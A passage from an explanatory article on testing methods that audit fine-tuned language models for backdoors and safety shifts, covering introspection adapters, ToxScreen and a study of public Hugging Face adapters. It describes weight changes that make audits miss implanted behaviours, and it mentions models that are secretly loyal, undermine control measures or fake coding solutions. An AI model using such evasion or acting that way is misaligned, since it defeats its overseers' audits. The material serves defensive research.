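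All the AuditBench behaviours came from LoRA adapters, but an attacker can also fine-tune every weight. The topic interpreter that Goel and colleagues trained on rank-1 adapters generalised to full fine-tuning far better on Gemma3-4B than on Qwen3-4B.

In the Qwen models, when the prompt contained the trigger, ordinary questions revealed the topic almost as well after full fine-tuning as with rank-1 adapters. But a direct question about the topic, also with the trigger, scored 1.88 out of 5 after full fine-tuning, down from 3.28 with the adapters. The backdoor still worked, but the model was less able to describe it. This may partly explain the interpreter's difficulty with Qwen, but it can't be the full explanation, because the direct question's score also fell on Gemma, from 4.09 to 3.26, and the interpreter still did well there.

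Goel and colleagues expect fine-tunes from outside the laboratory to be harder still, because they often change many behaviours at once.

### Backdoors that would never reach users

Hughes and colleagues, who built ToxScreen, object to the field's test backdoors, including their own. They argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would pass an ordinary audit, because nobody would deploy a model that failed one. The model must therefore keep its capabilities and behave reasonably without the trigger. They think inexpensive supervised fine-tunes often fail this standard.

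The ToxScreen paper by Hughes and colleagues calls the backdoors high-quality and reports negligible damage on clean tasks, but their post about it says that naive techniques often damage models too badly to deploy. The measurements partly support both accounts. Accuracy on three tests of reasoning and common sense stayed close to that of clean controls, but results on TruthfulQA shifted and the models became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, so whether such a model would pass an audit depends on what the auditor checks.

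They also object to implanted backdoors in which one exact phrase sets off one exact behaviour. They are concerned about cases such as a model that is secretly loyal to a particular person or a model that undermines the measures its developers use to control it, neither of which would need a code word.

A capable attacker could also prepare for the audit by altering the model's weights. Merrill and Medley (2026) showed in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* that this can make introspection adapters miss most implanted behaviours.

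The main reply to these objections is that researchers can't score a method without knowing the right answer. Goel and colleagues call this the ground-truth problem. It is much easier to build two models with a known difference than to discover the difference between two existing ones, so researchers can choose the difference first and then train a model to have it.

Hughes and colleagues also defend simple backdoors as a baseline, because a defence that fails on them is likely to fail on more sophisticated ones. If so, failures in the laboratory are better evidence about real backdoors than successes are. This inference is reasonable for methods that benefit from the traces of narrow training, since a careful attacker would leave fewer traces. It is less certain for methods that search for strings. In ToxScreen, the planted trigger often ranked below ordinary jailbreaks, and crude fine-tuning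 had made the models more vulnerable to such jailbreaks. An attacker who avoided this side effect would leave fewer competing strings, so a strong single-token trigger might be easier to find.

### Behaviours nobody planted for the test

Researchers can also test a method on something other than the change its developers planted. Shenoy and colleagues did this in a limited way by testing AuditBench behaviours already in the base model, where correct reports fell to 8–10%. They were surprised that the rate didn't fall to zero, since the adapter could have treated anything present throughout its training as normal.

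However, both behaviours in this experiment were also planted: the bias towards Anthropic researchers and a habit of faking solutions to impossible coding problems. The result shows that an adapter can sometimes detect an older fine-tune, but not that it can detect a behaviour that arose by itself. An adapter's reports on an ordinary model are also hard to check, because there is no complete list of the model's real behaviours.

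Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, found a way to get known answers without planting anything. They downloaded 213 adapters that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can weaken a model's safety training by accident, so they measured how each adapter had changed the model's response to 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. The shift for adapter $i$ in category $c$ was

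$$\Delta e_{i,c} = e_c(M_i) - e_c(M_0)$$

where $e_c$ is the average score, $M_i$ is the fine-tuned model and $M_0$ is the original. A positive shift means that the model became riskier.

They trained introspection adapters to report these shifts and tested them on fine-tunes by uploaders who did not appear in the training set. They also designed a new kind of adapter. In the standard design, the interpreter's own contribution to a layer, $BAx$, depends only on the layer's input $x$. In the new design, the layer computes

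$$h = W_0x + B\,\big[A_1 n(W_0x)\,;\, A_2 n(\Delta h)\big]$$

where $W_0x$ is the original model's output, $\Delta h$ is the fine-tune's contribution, $n$ rescales a vector and the brackets join two vectors end to end. Each layer of the interpreter can now examine the fine-tune's contribution separately from the original model's output.

The next table shows the percentage of new fine-tunes that each method correctly classified as safer, riskier or neither. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

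| Method | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma3-12B, familiar categories | Gemma3-12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer every time | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Direct question, no adapter | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| New adapter | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

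When both the fine-tune and the category were new, the standard adapter was less accurate than giving the same answer every time. The new adapter beat that constant answer by about eight points on Qwen and one point on Gemma. A method can raise its accuracy by favouring the most common answer, so Yoshida and colleagues also used macro-F1, which gives each of the three answers equal weight. On Gemma, the standard adapter scored 36.7 on macro-F1, the new one 26.3, and the constant answer 22.5.

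The test set held only about a tenth of the 213 fine-tunes, or roughly 21 across both base models, so small differences mean little. The researchers acknowledge that the classification results don't show a clear practical advantage for adapters over the probe. Adapters can also describe a change in words, and both kinds did this much better than the fine-tuned model did when asked directly.

These were real fine-tunes, but the task was easier than an open investigation because each question named the category to report on. The method of obtaining answers also wouldn't extend to hidden triggers. It relies on ordinary harmful requests, which reveal an accidental loss of safety but wouldn't activate a backdoor unless one of them happened to contain its trigger. Otherwise, the backdoored model would be labeled as unchanged.
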